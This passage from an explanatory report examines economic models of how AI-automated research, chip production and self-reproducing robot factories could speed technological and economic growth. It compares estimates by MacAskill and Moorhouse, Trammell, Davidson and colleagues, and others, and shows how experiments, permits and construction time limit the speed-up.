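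The 25-fold growth makes little difference while AI contributes only a small part of all research. It becomes decisive once AI systems together do about as much research thinking as people, which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect within two decades and perhaps much sooner. They then ask how much total research effort would have to rise for the next ten years to bring as much technological progress as a hundred years at the recent rate.

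Their model includes two kinds of diminishing returns. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's efforts. Under these assumptions, fitting a century of progress into a decade requires research effort to rise about 600-fold over the decade, or nearly double every year. Counting researcher-years provides a rough check. At 4 per cent a year, effort grows about 50-fold in an ordinary century. To fit the same number of researcher-years into a decade, effort must end up several hundred times higher than it started.

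| | Growth in research effort over ten years |
|---|---|
| Needed for a century of progress | 600-fold |
| Needed with an allowance for experiments and equipment | 10,000-fold |
| Conservative forecast after AI matches human research | 10 million-fold |

The allowance rounds 600 up to 1,000 and multiplies it by ten. Even the conservative forecast, which assumes that training runs stop growing and AI research effort rises only fivefold a year, would exceed the requirement a thousand times over. But by the model's estimate, ten million times the effort brings only a little over three centuries of progress, so returns to extra effort diminish steeply.

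MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the need for experiments wouldn't prevent a century of progress in a decade. AI researchers could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the rest. Society would also have a strong incentive to build more laboratories. These are good reasons to expect fewer and better experiments. But the tenfold allowance depends on more thinking making up for waiting, and it can't make up for the 48 months of dosing and follow-up in the invented cancer programme.

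They also argue that overall progress depends on the average across fields, not on the slowest field. Mathematics and computer science could advance enough to make up for a complete lack of progress in medicine. Whether this argument holds depends on how the fields combine. Suppose research becomes 20 times faster in five fields and stays at today's speed in another five. The average speed-up is 10.5 times. But if a new product needs one result from each field, in sequence, and each used to take equally long, the product arrives only 1.9 times sooner.

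Both numbers can be right because they measure different things. Discoveries could accumulate while most products still waited for a slow test, as with drugs. The average is also a poor guide to dangers that need little physical testing, such as new ways to attack computer systems, because the fastest fields matter most there.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, questions whether research could absorb so much effort. Research may not scale like a bakery, where doubling every input at least doubles the bread, because twice as many researchers may produce the same paper twice. Trammell also imagines engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then repeat the process.

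There is therefore a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at once. Better tools, such as a simulator accurate enough to test many factory layouts side by side, can raise it. MacAskill and Moorhouse account for duplicated effort, but in models like theirs a large enough team can make progress at any speed. Trammell suggests measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and seeing when extra agents stop helping. Until somebody does this, we won't know how much of the ten-million-fold increase would be wasted.

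### When growth would explode

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the conditions under which progress would keep speeding up. In the model, automated research produces both technological and economic feedback. Progress in one field makes research in others more productive, as when better chips speed up software research, and a richer economy can pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Cunningham and colleagues use a similar condition for self-sustaining acceleration, described in an earlier section.

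Suppose each doubling of technology takes three times as much research as the one before. If the last doubling made researchers twice as productive, and the richer economy pays for 1.6 times as many of them, research effort rises 3.2-fold. The next doubling then takes 3/3.2, or about 94 per cent, as long as the last. If the economy pays for only 1.2 times as many researchers, effort rises 2.4-fold and the next doubling takes 25 per cent longer than the last, so progress slows.

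In the first case, every doubling is shorter than the last by the same proportion. If the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings fit into 1/(1 − 0.9375) = 16 years. Mathematicians call that end point a singularity. Davidson and colleagues reach one within six years in a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, in which AI does all software research but only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors.

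They find that bottlenecks don't prevent the growth explosion if tasks are automated fast enough. Jones and Tonetti reach much the same conclusion, since growth in their faster scenario also explodes once machines have taken over the last weak links. The two papers differ mainly on how soon that happens.

But automating tasks doesn't remove waiting time. Suppose that in the 16-year example each doubling needs at least one round of experiments, and a round takes three months. Progress accelerates for about 12 years, until a doubling takes three months, and then stays at that rate. Progress of 16-fold a year is still extraordinarily fast, but it isn't a singularity. If a round takes a year, progress never accelerates. The calendar time of one round therefore sets the maximum speed of growth.

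Trammell's limit works in a similar way, though better tools can raise it. If the tools for dividing up research improve as fast as research effort grows, the explosion happens as the standard models predict. If they improve more slowly but still faster than technology in general, the explosion happens later. If they can only keep improving at an ordinary exponential rate, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

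### Software, chip designs and chip plants

AI can improve itself through better software, better chips or more chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each of these feedback loops could sustain accelerating progress without the other two. The lengths in the table are rough figures for today's industry.

| Feedback loop | What it mostly waits for | Time for one round | Chance of sustaining acceleration alone |
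|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Experiments and training runs | Months | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Design, testing and production in existing plants | One to two years | About 65% |
| Chip production | New plants and the machines inside them | Two to four years | About 80% |

The slowest loop, building more plants, is the most likely to keep going, while the loop that could start an acceleration first, improving algorithms, is the most likely to run out. This is probably because a company can double its output by building a second plant identical to the first, like Trammell's bakery, but each new algorithm has to improve on the last.

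Six years allows about ten software rounds at seven months each, as in the earlier example, four rounds of chip design at 18 months each, or two generations of chip plants at three years each. The six-year simulation must therefore depend mainly on software. If software progress levelled off after two years, further acceleration would require new chips and might pause while they were designed and made.

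Fast minds could make each round of designing and producing a chip much shorter, since designing a chip and checking the design are mostly thinking. The wafer then spends roughly three months in an advanced plant, going through hundreds of steps, some of which have to happen in order. A new plant needs land, power, a permit and machines that few companies know how to make. AI can help with all of these, but an official still has to grant the permit and suppliers still have to provide the machines.

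### Factories that build factories

Once people had helped build enough capable robots, the robots could mine materials, make parts and assemble more robots, so the number of workers would no longer limit production across industry.

Robots would probably get cheaper as more were built. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the price of solar panels has dropped more than 200-fold since 1976, while installed capacity has risen more than 100,000-fold. Capacity therefore doubled about 17 times, and the price fell by roughly 27 per cent with each doubling. Robots may not follow the same curve, because they have many more moving parts.

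Forethought tentatively estimates that the number of robots would double every year. At that rate, three million robots would take between eight and nine years to reach a billion. Yearly doubling is much slower than Hanson's monthly doubling, but about 20 times as fast as the world economy doubles now.

It may seem impossible for industry to double in a year when a factory takes two years to build. But owners can start new factories before the earlier ones are finished. Suppose machines can produce their own replacement value every three months, and all of their output goes into new factories, where it becomes useful only when construction ends. If r is the yearly growth rate and L is the construction time in years, then:

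r = 4 × e^(−rL)

A construction time of two years adds only about eight months to the time industry takes to double. Industry doubles every two months if construction takes no time, about every five and a half months if it takes eight months, as in the fastest Chinese projects, and every ten months or slightly more if it takes two years, as in most Western countries.

A fixed limit on how much work people can do each year constrains growth much more than a fixed delay. If a permit takes six months but the office can issue any number at once, industry can keep doubling. If officials can process only 1,000 permits a year, industry can lawfully build at most 1,000 factories a year, and growth soon stops being exponential. The same applies to safety inspectors, judges and the neighbours whose consent a builder needs. Approving a whole class of factories in advance would remove the limit on permits.

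Estimates of a yearly doubling describe what machines could do, but don't account for whether people would let them do it or buy what the machines made.

The table compares the assumptions. The speeds aren't directly comparable, because some refer to the whole economy and others to technology or industry alone.

| Estimate | What it assumes about human-paced steps | Can they be replaced? | Resulting speed |
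|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, past pattern | Human tasks hold back output, but waiting matters only through its cost | Yes, at about the historical pace | Growth of 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer pattern | The same | Yes, much faster, though a few tasks might stay human | Nearly 10% a year by 2040, exploding around 2060 if no task stays human |
| Cowen | About half of the economy adopts AI late, and institutions limit the rest | Only over decades | An extra half percentage point of growth a year |
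| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Ten times more research effort makes up for slow experiments and scarce equipment | Mostly, in research, while human decisions lag behind | A century of technological progress in a decade |
| Davidson and colleagues | Bottlenecks matter only until automation overtakes them | Yes, fully in software research and 5% elsewhere | A singularity within six years |
| Self-reproducing industry | People help to build the first robots, and permits and consent don't limit growth | Yes, by robots | Industry doubles about once a year |
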